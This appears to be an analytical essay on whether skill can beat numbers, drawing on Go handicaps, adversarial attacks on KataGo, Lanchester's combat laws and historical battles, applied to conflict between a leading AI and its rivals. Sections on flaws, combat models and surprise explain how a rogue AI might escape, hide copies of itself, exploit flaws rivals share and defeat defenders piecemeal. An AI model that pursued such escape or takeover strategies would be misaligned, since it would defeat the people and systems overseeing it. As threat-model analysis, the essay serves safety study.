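An extra knight at the start of a chess game matters more when the players are stronger. Eight-year-olds lose pieces by accident all the time, so the knight rarely decides their games, whereas a master seldom gives it back for nothing. If this trend continues beyond human level, a head start should help a strong engine even more, as the results from uneven openings suggest.

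For a contest between AI systems, this matters more than Leela's victories over grandmasters. Leela can win without a rook because it is vastly better than the people it plays, who make mistakes it can exploit. A rival nearly as capable as the leader would make far fewer. Kaufman thinks the odds versions are also better than normal engines at playing from behind against other engines, but that their advantage is smaller than it is against humans or programs that imitate them. A leader with a small capability margin therefore can't start far behind in resources, such as money, computers or, in war, numbers, and expect to win.

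### Two stones in Go

Go has a finer scale of handicaps. Each stone is roughly a free move at the start, and amateur ranks are about one stone apart, so a player three ranks stronger gives their opponent three stones. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, computer programs before DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten top-ranked professionals only with a head start of four or five stones.

Professionals now receive handicap stones when they play the best programs. In July 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz (2026), in *go lives*, describes as roughly one extra move. The handicap between the best programs and the best humans has thus shifted by six or seven stones in the programs' favor, though match conditions varied.

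Shin also had far more time. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organizers intended the stones and the time together to make the match about even. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

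A two-stone handicap is worth about 17 or 18 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, gives Shin a 99 percent chance of winning at the start of the last game. Such estimates normally assume two equally good players, and Shin had the same handicap in the game he lost, so his real chance against KataGo was probably a good deal lower.

In the second game, he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. titotal exchanged pieces for the same reason. The side that is ahead in resources but behind in skill usually does best by making the contest smaller and simpler, while the more skillful side tries to keep it complicated.

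### Beating KataGo through a flaw

KataGo has also lost from an even start to a program that is much worse at Go. *Adversarial policies in Go*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), presents a program trained only to beat KataGo. The program practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from its defeats, and found a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges.

| KataGo's search per move | KataGo's level against normal opponents | Attacker's win rate |
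|---|---|---|
| None | Among the top 100 players in Europe | 100% |
| 4,096 steps | Superhuman | 97.3% |
| 10 million steps | Superhuman | 72% |

The attacker searched only 600 steps per move. Wang and colleagues found that its ordinary play is poor enough for human amateurs to beat it easily. When its trick failed in the published games, it lost by 127 to 283 points on a board with 361 intersections. Strong human players have learned the trick and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

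Extra search helped KataGo only slowly against the attacker, which amateurs can beat. The attacker's win rates correspond to an Elo lead of about 620 points when KataGo used 4,096 search steps and 160 points when it used 10 million, so KataGo recovered only about 40 points per doubling of its search. If that rate held, KataGo would need roughly 16 times as many steps as the 10 million to break even.

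Training against the weakness has not removed it either. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). One version of KataGo had trained on hand-made examples of the troublesome positions, another went through repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a third program used a different kind of network. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but new attackers trained against each program beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. The programs had learned to handle particular examples but not whatever general idea would have protected them.

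### Cycles of who beats whom

Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no set of ratings can describe all three results. If we rated the attacker from its games against KataGo alone, it would rank as the best Go player in the world, but from its games against people, we'd expect it to lose to KataGo every time.

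Czarnecki and colleagues studied such cycles across many games in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). In the spinning top of the title, height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles among players at that level. The top is widest in the middle, where players can be about equally good in many different ways, and narrow near both ends. There are few ways to play almost perfectly, so the best players resemble each other and the more skillful one usually wins. The human chess and Chinese chess records discussed earlier have the same shape.

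There are two possible explanations for why a superhuman program is part of such a glaring cycle, and both probably contain some truth. First, a program can be superhuman without being near perfect. KataGo still makes mistakes on the full board, and it may be closer to the wide part of the spinning top than its record against humans suggests. Second, the attacker came from a long, deliberate search for a player that beats one particular opponent, and nothing like it appears in a database of ordinary games.

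### Who would find the flaws?

These results make LeCun's idea that a specialized machine could neutralize a more general one more plausible, but they don't support his claim that it would win every time. Defenders much weaker than a rogue AI system might beat it if they knew of a flaw like KataGo's. The company that built the system might have a copy to practice against, in which case searching for weaknesses could help the defenders more than a large improvement in their general ability.

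But the attacker needed a very large number of practice games against an opponent that did not change. A rogue system might change itself after escaping, leaving the defenders' copy out of date. It might also learn what went wrong after a single loss. Flaws are also harder to test in the real world, because nobody can replay a conflict thousands of times.

The leader can use the same method, and may be better at it. If it obtained copies of its rivals' software, it could practice against them in private until it found a way to beat them. Rivals with similar training might all have the same flaw, in which case their number would hardly matter and the leader wouldn't need any capability margin. An outsider less capable than any of them could also find the flaw first and defeat systems that had seemed safe because no other system was far ahead of them.

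## How do numbers trade against quality in models of combat?

In a fight, ten rivals can attack separately, each doing damage until the leader stops it, whereas players who pool their efforts in a game act as one opponent making one series of moves. In mathematical models of combat, how much better a single fighter must be to survive depends heavily on how many enemies can attack it at once.

The best-known models come from the English engineer Frederick Lanchester. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), he compared combat with swords, where each man usually faces one opponent, to combat with guns, where many can shoot at one. He found that superior numbers are worth far more with guns.

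### The square law

Take two forces with x and y members. In each unit of time, a member of the first force destroys a members of the second, and a member of the second destroys b members of the first. If everyone can aim at an enemy throughout the battle, the numbers fall at these rates:

dx/dt = −b·y

dy/dt = −a·x

Multiply the first equation by a·x and the second by b·y, and their right-hand sides become identical. It follows that the quantity

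a·x² − b·y²

stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, only the second force can ever reach zero, so the first force wins. A force's strength is therefore the quality of its members multiplied by the *square* of their number. This is the square law.

Extra soldiers help in two ways, because they add to their side's fire and also spread the enemy's fire over more targets. Lanchester gave the example of a machine-gunner who can do as much damage as sixteen riflemen. It takes 250 machine-gunners to match 1,000 riflemen, so each is worth only four riflemen. Because there are a quarter as many gunners as riflemen, each gunner receives four times as much fire and lasts a quarter as long.

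### The linear law

Now suppose the battle is a series of duels. The larger force can't use its extra members until someone in a duel falls, so losses depend on the size of the smaller force:

dx/dt = −b·min(x, y)

dy/dt = −a·min(x, y)

Now a·x − b·y stays constant, and a force's strength is its quality multiplied by its number. This is the linear law. *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* (Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, 2003) credits the duel equations to two biologists, Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge. Lanchester had described duels only in words.

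Lanchester's own equations for the linear law describe unaimed fire, as when guns shell a ridge without seeing who is on it. Each shell is more likely to hit someone if more people are there, so each side's losses depend on both numbers:

dx/dt = −b·x·y

dy/dt = −a·x·y

Dividing one equation by the other again shows that a·x − b·y is constant. A large force still fires more, but it is also easier to hit.

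The winner can depend on which law applies. In another of Lanchester's examples, 100 of the machine-gunners meet 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire at an area, the gunners win because their strength is 16 × 100, or 1,600, against 1,200. If the riflemen rush forward until everyone can aim, the square law applies. Even if half the riflemen are lost on the way and the gunners lose nobody, the riflemen's strength is 600², or 360,000, against 16 × 100², or 160,000. The larger force should therefore accept heavy losses to reach a position where all its members can aim.

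### Defeating an enemy in parts

The square law also gives a force a strong reason to fight its enemies separately. Lanchester calculated that an army of 50,000 is equal to an army of 40,000 followed by one of 30,000, since 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies join before the battle, they are nearly twice as strong as the army of 50,000.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that a force split into N equal parts that are fought one after another has its strength cut by a factor of N. In its example, red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins a single battle because its strength is 4 and green's is 3. If green can fight the two halves of red one after the other, it wins both battles and has 58 percent of its units left.

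The advantage comes from keeping one's own force together while the enemy's is divided. If both sides split in half and fight two identical battles at once, the result is the same as in one large battle. Under the linear law, splitting the enemy doesn't help. If 1,000 soldiers fight two groups of 500 equally good soldiers in turn, both sides are wiped out under the linear law, whereas under the square law the larger force has about 707 soldiers left.

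*Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) considers a commander who must divide a force among several separate battles before they start. Under the square law, half the force needed to wipe out an enemy group destroys only 13 percent of it. To destroy as many enemies as possible, the commander should therefore send each battlefield either nothing or exactly enough to wipe out the enemy there, with at most one exception. A leader that can't defeat all its rivals at once would do best to finish off some and ignore the rest for now. Whether ignoring them is safe depends on what they do in the meantime.

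### One leader against N rivals

Lanchester warned that his law rests on averages and doesn't hold exactly for small numbers. For one fighter against a few, we can work out the result directly.

Suppose the leader does damage A times as fast as one rival and can withstand D times as much damage. Its quality, Q, is A × D. If the unit of time is how long one rival would take to destroy another, the leader takes 1/A units to destroy each rival.

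If ten rivals attack together, all ten do damage while the leader destroys the first, nine while it destroys the second, and so on. The total damage is

(10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1) / A = 55 / A

The leader survives if D is greater than 55/A, so its quality must exceed 55. Against N rivals attacking all at once, its quality must exceed N(N + 1)/2. If they come one at a time, only one does damage at any moment, so the total damage is N divided by A and the leader's quality need only exceed N. For ten rivals, fighting them one at a time lowers the required quality from 55 to 10.

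These figures are less extreme than they look, because quality is the product of two abilities, doing damage and withstanding it. A leader that is 7.4 times as good as a rival at both has a quality of 55, and one that is 3.2 times as good at both has a quality of 10. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons argue that the two abilities usually go together in hand-to-hand fighting, where strength and skill help a fighter both attack and defend. They are less closely linked in fighting with guns, because a gun does little to protect its user from being shot.

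The square law would require a quality of 100 against ten rivals. The figure here is about half that because a single leader fights at full strength until it is destroyed, while an army loses firepower with every casualty.

Many situations lie between these extremes, because only some of the rivals can reach the leader at once while the others wait to replace them.

| Rivals, out of ten, able to attack at once | Quality the leader must exceed |
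|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 55 |

The leader's circumstances can lower the requirement further. If it fights its rivals one at a time and can repair all its damage between fights, it only has to be better than a single rival, however many there are. If one attack harms all ten rivals equally, the leader needs a quality of only 10 even when they attack together. An attack on a flaw in software they share might do this. Running copies of itself also helps the leader, because under the square law doubling the number of copies adds as much strength as quadrupling each copy's quality.

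### Comparison with pooled players

To have an even chance against N fully pooled rivals, the leader needs N times one rival's Bradley–Terry strength, the same multiple as for duels. But in the calculation above, the fighter with even slightly higher quality always wins a duel, so quality there isn't a Bradley–Terry strength.

Adding luck allows a fairer comparison. Suppose one hit eliminates anyone and hits come at random, with the leader landing s hits on average in the time one rival lands one. The leader wins a duel with probability s / (s + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Against i rivals at once, it lands the first hit with probability s / (s + i). To beat ten rivals who attack together, it has to land the first hit ten times in a row, as the number of remaining rivals falls from ten to one.

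| How the leader meets ten rivals | Elo lead for an even chance | Elo lead for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled into one player | 400 | 782 |
| One at a time | 458 | 790 |
| All attacking at once | 752 | 1,086 |

The leader needs a lead about 300 points larger to beat opponents who attack simultaneously than to beat them in separate fights. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, gaining those 300 points takes about four times as much training compute. Ten separate attackers are also much harder to beat than ten pooled players, because the leader has to eliminate every attacker but needs only one victory over the pooled players.

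### Knights, swordsmen and ants

Both laws imply that open ground should favor numbers, while obstacles should favor quality by keeping the larger force from using all its members. Lymbery, Webber and Didham tested this first in a video game and then with ants (*Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, 2023).

Lymbery and colleagues used the game Age of Empires II, in which players can build maps and set computer-controlled armies against each other. They had nine Teutonic Knights, a strong type of soldier, fight growing numbers of weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. On open maps, the knights could defeat up to 50 swordsmen, but 60 surrounded and overwhelmed them. On maps where water forced the swordsmen through narrow gaps, nine knights could defeat up to 70.

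The difference is in the expected direction, but a rough calculation suggests that even the open maps didn't fully follow the square law. According to Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles*, a single knight won against small groups of swordsmen and lost to five or more. If it could beat four, the formula above puts its quality between 10 and 15. Nine such knights should then beat about 30 to 35 swordsmen under the square law and 90 to 135 under the linear law. The results, 50 and 70, fall between these predictions. Swordsmen have to stand next to an enemy to strike, so even on open ground a large crowd of them can't all attack nine knights at once.

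For the second test, the researchers put 20 Australian meat ants in a container with 5 to 200 Argentine ants. A meat ant is about 8 millimeters long and an Argentine ant about 2, and ZME Science reports that the meat ant weighs nearly 40 times as much. Some containers were bare, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor that divided the space into lanes.

The meat ants killed every Argentine ant in every battle, even when outnumbered ten to one. More meat ants died as the number of opponents rose, but fewer died in the containers with lanes. This supports the prediction about obstacles, but the experiment didn't find the point at which the weaker side would win. Winning at ten to one would mean that a meat ant had at least 100 times the quality of an Argentine ant under the square law, or at least ten times under the linear law.

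Termites give a more direct test of the square law, because the two sides can be almost equal in quality. In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (Clifton, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), workers from rival colonies fought 27 battles in small dishes, either 25 against 25 or 40 against 10. Larger numbers helped, but less than the square law predicts. Videos showed that each termite became better at killing when its nestmates were nearby, which is a different cause from the one Lanchester proposed.

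Difficulty coordinating can also offset the advantage of a larger group. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, a review of conflicts between animal groups, finds that larger groups usually win, with few exceptions. Vervet monkeys are one exception. Their larger groups spread out more, and more spread-out groups are less likely to win.

### Open and obstructed ground for AI systems

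These battles are an analogy for conflict between AI systems, which don't fight on a field. The equivalent of open ground would be a conflict in which every rival can act against the leader at the same time. For example, ten companies' AI systems might all know which computers the leader is using, have permission to attack them, and be able to do so over the internet. Each new attacker would add to the damage and give the leader one more opponent to deal with.

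On obstructed ground, most rivals could not join the fight. The leader might be running in a data center that only its owner can enter, or it might attack companies one at a time, with each company's network closed to the others' AI systems. Laws, secrecy and incompatible software could have the same effect as the water barriers in the game. Separating networks is a standard way to stop an intruder from spreading, but if it also keeps helpers out, it may let the leader fight ten defenders one at a time instead of all at once.

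Unaimed fire may also have an equivalent. If a rogue AI system had hidden copies of itself on unknown machines, the defenders would have to search or shut down large numbers of computers, most of them harmless. MacKay notes that the strength of a force firing blindly falls in proportion to the area over which its enemy has spread. Finding the copies would make each of the defenders' attacks more effective and let their numbers count under the square law.

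Defenders could also use decoys. MacKay shows that when enemy fire falls evenly on a mixed force, the force's strength is its number squared times the average effectiveness of its members. Adding ten harmless decoys to ten real fighters quadruples the squared number and halves the average effectiveness, which doubles the force's strength. This fails if the leader can tell the decoys from the real fighters.

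### What the models leave out

Lanchester expected readers to object that morale, leadership and luck matter too much for anyone to calculate the result of a battle. He replied that everyone already compares the sizes of armies, which is itself a calculation, and that it makes no sense to accept the simplest arithmetic but reject anything better. This is a good reason to ask how numbers matter, but it doesn't show that his equations describe a particular conflict, and attempts to fit them to real battles have had only partial success.

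The equations assume constant rates of damage, but real fighters tire, run short of ammunition and learn, and the tenth attacker on one target usually adds less than the second. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons model these diminishing returns by assuming that a group's killing rate levels off as its numerical advantage grows. In one version, the rate reaches half its maximum when the group outnumbers its enemy three to one. By their formula, a group outnumbered ten to one then needs about 24 times the enemy's individual fighting ability for an even fight, compared with 100 times under the square law. For AI systems, rates could change faster and in either direction, since the leader might capture more computers during the conflict and its rivals might fix the weakness it was exploiting.

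The models also assume that neither side retreats. *Collections* (2022), a blog post about pre-modern armies, describes a test in a Total War video game in which an army lost about half its soldiers before the rest ran away. It points out that real armies didn't behave like that. Many animals judge who would win and withdraw before a serious fight begins. If ten rivals attack a leader together but give up once it has destroyed three of them, the leader needs a quality of 27 rather than 55. A leader that expects to lose may also withdraw, and could try again later.

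The equations also leave out manoeuvre, which often determines how many fighters can attack at once. More elaborate versions include several types of unit and let attackers choose new targets as old ones fall. But *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) observes that models of mixed forces still describe only attrition between two sides. Two-sided equations also don't allow for rivals that fight one another as well as the leader. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) extends the equations to conflicts among several armies, but leaves open the best way for each army to divide its forces among its enemies.

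These equations also assume that both sides know they are at war and start fighting at the same moment, which is their most serious limitation for a conflict between AI systems. A leader that prepares in secret may eliminate several rivals before the others respond. If it disables five out of ten by surprise, it needs a quality of only 15 to beat the other five together. If it disables eight, it needs just over 3. Surprise could equally favor the rivals, who might find the leader before it is ready and attack it together.

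## What do real battles show about quality against numbers?

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel who became a military historian, spent decades trying to measure how much better one army fought than another. He called his measure the combat effectiveness value, or CEV. By his reckoning, an army with a CEV of 2 should be an even match for an enemy force twice its size, if both sides have similar weapons and positions.

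### How Dupuy measured quality

Dupuy began by scoring each weapon for its killing power. He added up the scores on each side and adjusted the totals for terrain, weather, surprise and the advantage of defending. This gave the ratio of combat power he would expect if the two armies were equally good. He then worked out a second ratio from what actually happened, using each side's casualties, the ground it gained or held, and how far it achieved its mission. The CEV is the second ratio divided by the first:

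CEV = actual ratio / expected ratio

*Technology And The Human Factor In War* (Dupuy, 1997) analyzes the Battle of Antietam in the American Civil War, where the Union general George McClellan attacked Robert E. Lee's 39,000 men with 89,000. McClellan had 2.3 times as many soldiers, but Lee's defensive position reduced the Union's expected advantage to 1.4 to 1. Lee's expected ratio was therefore 1/1.4, or 0.71. Lee held the battlefield, and Dupuy scored the actual result as 1.16 to 1 in Lee's favor. This gives Lee a combat effectiveness value (CEV) of 1.16 / 0.71, or 1.63.

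Dupuy believed that Northern and Southern soldiers were equally good, so he credited the whole 1.63 to generalship and rated Lee a 10 and McClellan a 6. That was his judgment, because the calculation measures the gap between expected and actual results, not its cause. Some people count Antietam as a Union victory, which would change the 1.16.

The table gives CEVs for later wars. Most are Dupuy's, but the Vietnam figures come from Christopher Lawrence's tests of Dupuy's model. Lawrence now heads The Dupuy Institute.

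| Better army | Opponent | CEV | Engagements behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Western Allies, 1943–45 | about 1.2 | Ten listed |
| Germany | Soviet Union, Kursk, 1943 | 2.4 | One corps's eight-day offensive |
| Israel | Egypt, 1967 | 1.75 | Part of a set of 19 from all fronts |
| Israel | Egypt, 1973 | 1.98 | Part of a set of 33 from all fronts |
| United States | North Vietnamese army | 1.6 | 3 |
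| United States | Viet Cong | 1.8 | 6 |
| Britain | Argentina, Falklands, 1982 | 2.5 to 4.0 | A rough estimate without detailed analysis |
| US-led coalition | Iraq, 1991 | Very high, but hard to pin down | The coalition won all 15 |

Dupuy noticed that the better army's advantage in casualties was usually about the square of its CEV. In the Kursk offensive, 100 Germans caused 4.64 times as many casualties per day as 100 Soviets did, and in the west the ratio was about 1.5. The square roots are 2.15 and 1.22, close to the German CEVs of 2.4 and 1.2. Lanchester's square law implies the same relationship, so a CEV of 2 means that each soldier is about four times as effective as an enemy soldier.

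### What else the number contains

The most serious criticism is that a CEV is a residual, what remains after Dupuy has accounted for everything he can measure. If he undervalues a tank, miscounts a division or overestimates the benefit of a hill, the error ends up in the CEV and looks like a difference in quality.

Lawrence (1997), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part VII)*, tests the model on British attacks in Operation Veritable, an Allied offensive in 1945. To match the results, the model needed a British combat effectiveness value (CEV) of 1.3. Lawrence couldn't fully explain such a high value and thought the model was giving the bonus to the wrong side. The British had fired a massive bombardment in one of these attacks, so artillery may account for part of their apparent advantage in quality.

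The weapon scores are also somewhat arbitrary. Taylor (1997), in *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models*, reports that Dupuy knew this but thought it mattered less if he scored every battle the same way. Taylor defends the method, but adds that the original records are incomplete and contradictory, so Dupuy's team had to fill the gaps with military judgment.

Ten battles also can't represent the whole war in the west, and historians tend to study unusual ones. Later researchers have rechecked the records and revised some of the Italian engagements that Dupuy used. Lawrence's institute has also changed its estimate for Kursk, using a German CEV of 2.5 in one test and 3.0 in later ones.

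Lawrence tested the model on 76 smaller engagements, from the First World War to the 1980s. With equal CEVs on both sides, it identified the winner in 68 percent of them, while picking the larger side would have been right in 67 percent. Once Lawrence added CEVs, the model was right in 84 percent, but he had calculated each CEV from the result of the same battle. He acknowledged that this would be meaningless unless an army's CEVs were fairly consistent from one battle to the next. He found some consistency, though the values for US Marines in 1918 varied a good deal.

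His best evidence comes from the wars after 1945, in which the larger side won only 47 percent of the engagements. The model initially got eight of these engagements wrong, and giving the better-trained side a CEV of around 2 corrected seven. An observer can know about training before a battle, so these CEVs are less likely to be mere error.

Dupuy had a broader reply to people who pointed out that small armies often win. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy’s Verities vs the Russo-Ukrainian War*, he held that the side with superior combat power always wins, if combat power includes surprise, terrain, defensive positions and troop quality. But this is nearly true by definition if we infer troop quality from the battle's result. The claim is useful only if the troops' CEV comes from earlier battles.

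### How well do numbers predict the winner?

Force ratios, meaning attackers per defender, are easier to check than CEVs. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus the 752 Case…* (2019) gives results for 672 engagements between 1904 and 1991, mostly from the Second World War.

| Attackers per defender | Attacker wins | Engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.49 | 22% | 9 |
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% | 77 |
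| 1.00–1.49 | 55% | 150 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% | 123 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% | 56 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% | 53 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% | 48 |
| 3.50–3.98 | 77% | 30 |
| 4.06–5.87 | 65% | 66 |
| 6.06–7.90 | 88% | 17 |
| 8.20–17.87 | 100% | 22 |

Larger attacking forces generally do better, but the relationship is weak. If we fit Tullock's contest formula to these figures, with the number of soldiers as the resource, the exponent is only about 0.8. Doubling the attackers then adds a little under 100 Elo points, compared with 120 when the strengths of pooled players add in full.

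This probably understates the value of numbers, because commanders attack with fewer soldiers when they have some other advantage and bring a large force when they expect strong resistance. Some of the engagements were also just probing attacks by a small part of the attacking force.

The American Civil War is a useful comparison because the two armies had similar weapons, training and officers. The Dupuy Institute's collection of posts, *The World War I Cases from the Division-level Database*, shows that outnumbered attackers won only 2 of 14 Civil War battles. Across all 243 battles in its records from 1600 to 1900, outnumbered attackers won a little over half the time, presumably because many of them had better troops or had chosen a good moment.

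Numbers also mattered more when the Western Allies fought the Germans in 1944. The Dupuy Institute's *More Combat Results Tables from War by Numbers* covers 116 engagements in France and Germany, between armies that Lawrence considers about equally competent. All five attacks made with roughly as many soldiers as the defenders, or fewer, failed. Attackers won 79 percent of the engagements in which they had between 1.15 and 1.88 times as many soldiers as the defenders, and all 42 in which they had at least 2.71 times as many. The same fit gives an exponent of about 4, so a moderate advantage in numbers was often enough to win.

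Results for British attacks in Italy were less clear. Excluding probing attacks, the British won 44 percent of the time at odds below two to one and 63 percent at higher odds. Even between similar armies, numbers don't always have such a strong effect.

### The three-to-one rule

Soldiers often say that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender. A 2014 US Army manual goes further and states that defenders have historically had a better than even chance of defeating an attacker with three times their strength. The institute's figures contradict this, since attackers won about 76 percent of the 101 engagements fought at odds of between 2.5 and 3.5 to one in their favor.

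The research organization RAND used a different version of the rule, in which an attacker with three times as many troops loses the same percentage of its force as a defender in prepared positions on mixed terrain. Lawrence (2010), in *Comparing the RAND Version of the 3:1 Rule to Real-World Data*, tested this version on 98 engagements at about three-to-one odds. The two sides' percentage losses were within a factor of two in only 19. In 71, the attacker's percentage loss was less than half the defender's. The rule fit 8 of the 14 attacks by armies that followed Soviet methods, and Lawrence suspects that the rule came from Soviet experience.

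Some evidence supports the rule. British attackers in Italy won only 3 of 10 engagements at odds between 3.18 and 3.49 to one. In the records, Arab armies lost every attack they made on Israeli forces at odds below 3.94 to one. These results suggest that an attacker may need three or four times as many soldiers as the defender when the defending troops are much better or hold strong positions, but not in general.

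The square law may also hold at one level of a war and not at another. *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat* (Davis, 1995) shows this with a simplified campaign in which each local battle follows the law, but the outcome across the whole front also depends on how quickly commanders learn of an attack and move their troops. An attacker with no overall advantage can still have a large one at a single point, but the defender may remove it by sending reserves in time.

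### Do Lanchester's laws fit real battles?

Lanchester's laws make a more precise prediction because they relate each side's losses to the size of the forces. Researchers often report how well a law fits as R², the share of the variation in losses that the law accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 means the law accounts for none of the variation.

The square law's best-known success is its fit to the American invasion of the Japanese island of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports an R² of 0.99 for the square law, but the linear law scored 0.90, and a third law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, scored 0.94. When both armies shrink steadily, many equations fit well, so the result doesn't strongly favor the square law.

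Daily records from two much larger battles, the Ardennes in 1944–45 and Kursk in 1943, provide a harder test. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic Lanchester laws fitted either battle well or consistently beat the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) had already rejected both the linear and square laws for the campaign as a whole. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, got a better fit by adding a factor for tactics and letting conditions change partway through. Adding adjustable quantities usually improves a fit, so this result supports the square law less than it seems to.

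*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews these attempts, including one by Lucas and Dinges, who counted only the soldiers fighting at Kursk on each day. They found an R² of 0.62 for the linear law and 0.29 for the square law. When they divided the battle into four phases, such as the attack on prepared defenses and the final withdrawal, every law reached about 0.8. Using the average losses in each phase, without the size of either army, also reached about 0.8. Losses at Kursk therefore depended more on what the armies were doing than on how many soldiers they had that day.

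Pincombe and colleagues then tested the Kursk data themselves. Under the square law, the ratio of Soviet to German losses should fall as the ratio of Soviet to German numbers rises. Instead, the two ratios rose together, with a correlation of 0.70. This may be because commanders send more troops where they expect heavy losses, although Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern.

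They also found that the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired had almost no relation to how many German soldiers were in the battle. Soviet losses, however, closely followed the amount of German ammunition fired multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, with a correlation of 0.89. This resembles Lanchester's model of unaimed fire, with German ammunition in place of German soldiers. Extra soldiers help only if they increase the damage their side does, and many of those at Kursk apparently didn't.

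Lanchester's laws don't fit smaller battles much better. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, analyzed 60 engagements in Italy, most lasting two or three days. She estimated an exponent that should be 0 under the square law and 1 under the linear law, and got −0.59, which would mean that troops become deadlier as their own side suffers losses. When she replaced numbers with Dupuy's measure of combat power, the exponent rose to a more plausible 0.47, but the correlation was still only 0.30.

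These failures mean that the margins calculated from Lanchester's equations, such as the quality of 55 that a lone leader needs against ten simultaneous attackers, are illustrations rather than forecasts. Numbers may still be important.

### Germany against a larger coalition

Germany in the Second World War is the closest large-scale parallel to one capable leader facing many weaker rivals. At Kursk in July 1943, the Germans attacked a heavily fortified Soviet position from the north and south. The northern attack soon stalled, while the southern one advanced for more than a week and caused far more casualties than it suffered.

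The difference in quality also shows in who won individual engagements. In the Dupuy Institute's records of fighting at Kursk and Kharkov in 1943, German attacks succeeded in 79 percent of 128 engagements, and Soviet attacks in 25 percent of 52. The two armies had roughly equivalent weapons. In a dozen Soviet attacks where the two sides were about equal in strength, the Soviets lost an average of nearly five soldiers for each German lost.

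Even so, the German offensive failed. The Soviet army group in the south began with about 1,100 tanks, and about 3,000 more joined the battle within a week. The Soviets also sent in a reserve army group, while the exhausted Germans had nothing comparable. A German division could be much better than the Soviet division it faced and still lose ground later because the Soviets could replace their losses.

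In the west, the difference was much smaller. Dupuy's CEV of 1.2 means that 100 Germans were worth about 120 Allied soldiers, and even that may be too high. In Lawrence's records from Italy, German attackers won only 5 of 18 engagements. At odds between about 1.2 and 1.5 to one, German attackers won 3 of 6 and American attackers 11 of 26, a difference too small to show much about quality.

Germany's opponents combined their strengths even when they fought on separate fronts. Each front occupied German troops who could not fight on another, and American and British aid helped the Soviets fly more aircraft. Germany also could not defeat one opponent before facing the next. According to Dupuy, "Allied numbers, not technology" defeated the better German army.

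A side that fights better and has more resources can still lose a war. Dupuy thought the United States had arguably won every battle in Vietnam. He wrote that it lost the war because of the quality of American political leadership and the determination of the North Vietnamese.

### The Gulf War as an analogy for an AI lead

In 1991, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after six weeks of bombing and four days of ground combat. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, reports that the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 war. At the battle of 73 Easting, one American unit with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles in the whole battle, while Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

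Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, uses this war to illustrate what a lead in AI could mean. *AGI as National Security*, which summarizes his argument, says that a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology produced total dominance even though the two sides had similar numbers. If superintelligent AI compressed a century of military research into a few years, whoever controlled it would have an even larger lead.

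Stephen Biddle, a defense analyst, argues that technology alone didn't keep losses low. The bombing left about 2,000 Iraqi tanks intact, and at least 600 of them were in units that resisted the main American attack. Better ground weapons don't explain the low losses either. Many US Marines fought in 1960s tanks that lacked the thermal sights, larger guns and advanced armor of the Army's newer ones, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks, even though their opponents included heavy Iraqi divisions.

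Biddle concludes that skill and technology together explain why Iraq lost so completely. Iraqi mistakes let the coalition's weapons work almost as well as they did on a test range. Against an opponent that made fewer mistakes, the same weapons would have achieved much less, and coalition casualties might have reached or exceeded prewar expectations. Iraq's lack of skill isn't a full explanation by itself, because other armies have fought just as badly without losing so completely.

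Other writers put more weight on the human side. Dupuy thought the coalition would have won almost as easily without the air war, though it would have suffered more casualties and probably needed more than four days. Mueller complains in *The Perfect Enemy* that American analysts tend to ignore the enemy, and he has argued that the Iraqis hardly fought. That was true of many conscripts near the border, but at 73 Easting, Iraq's elite Republican Guard fired on the Americans at close range and counterattacked after losing its positions.

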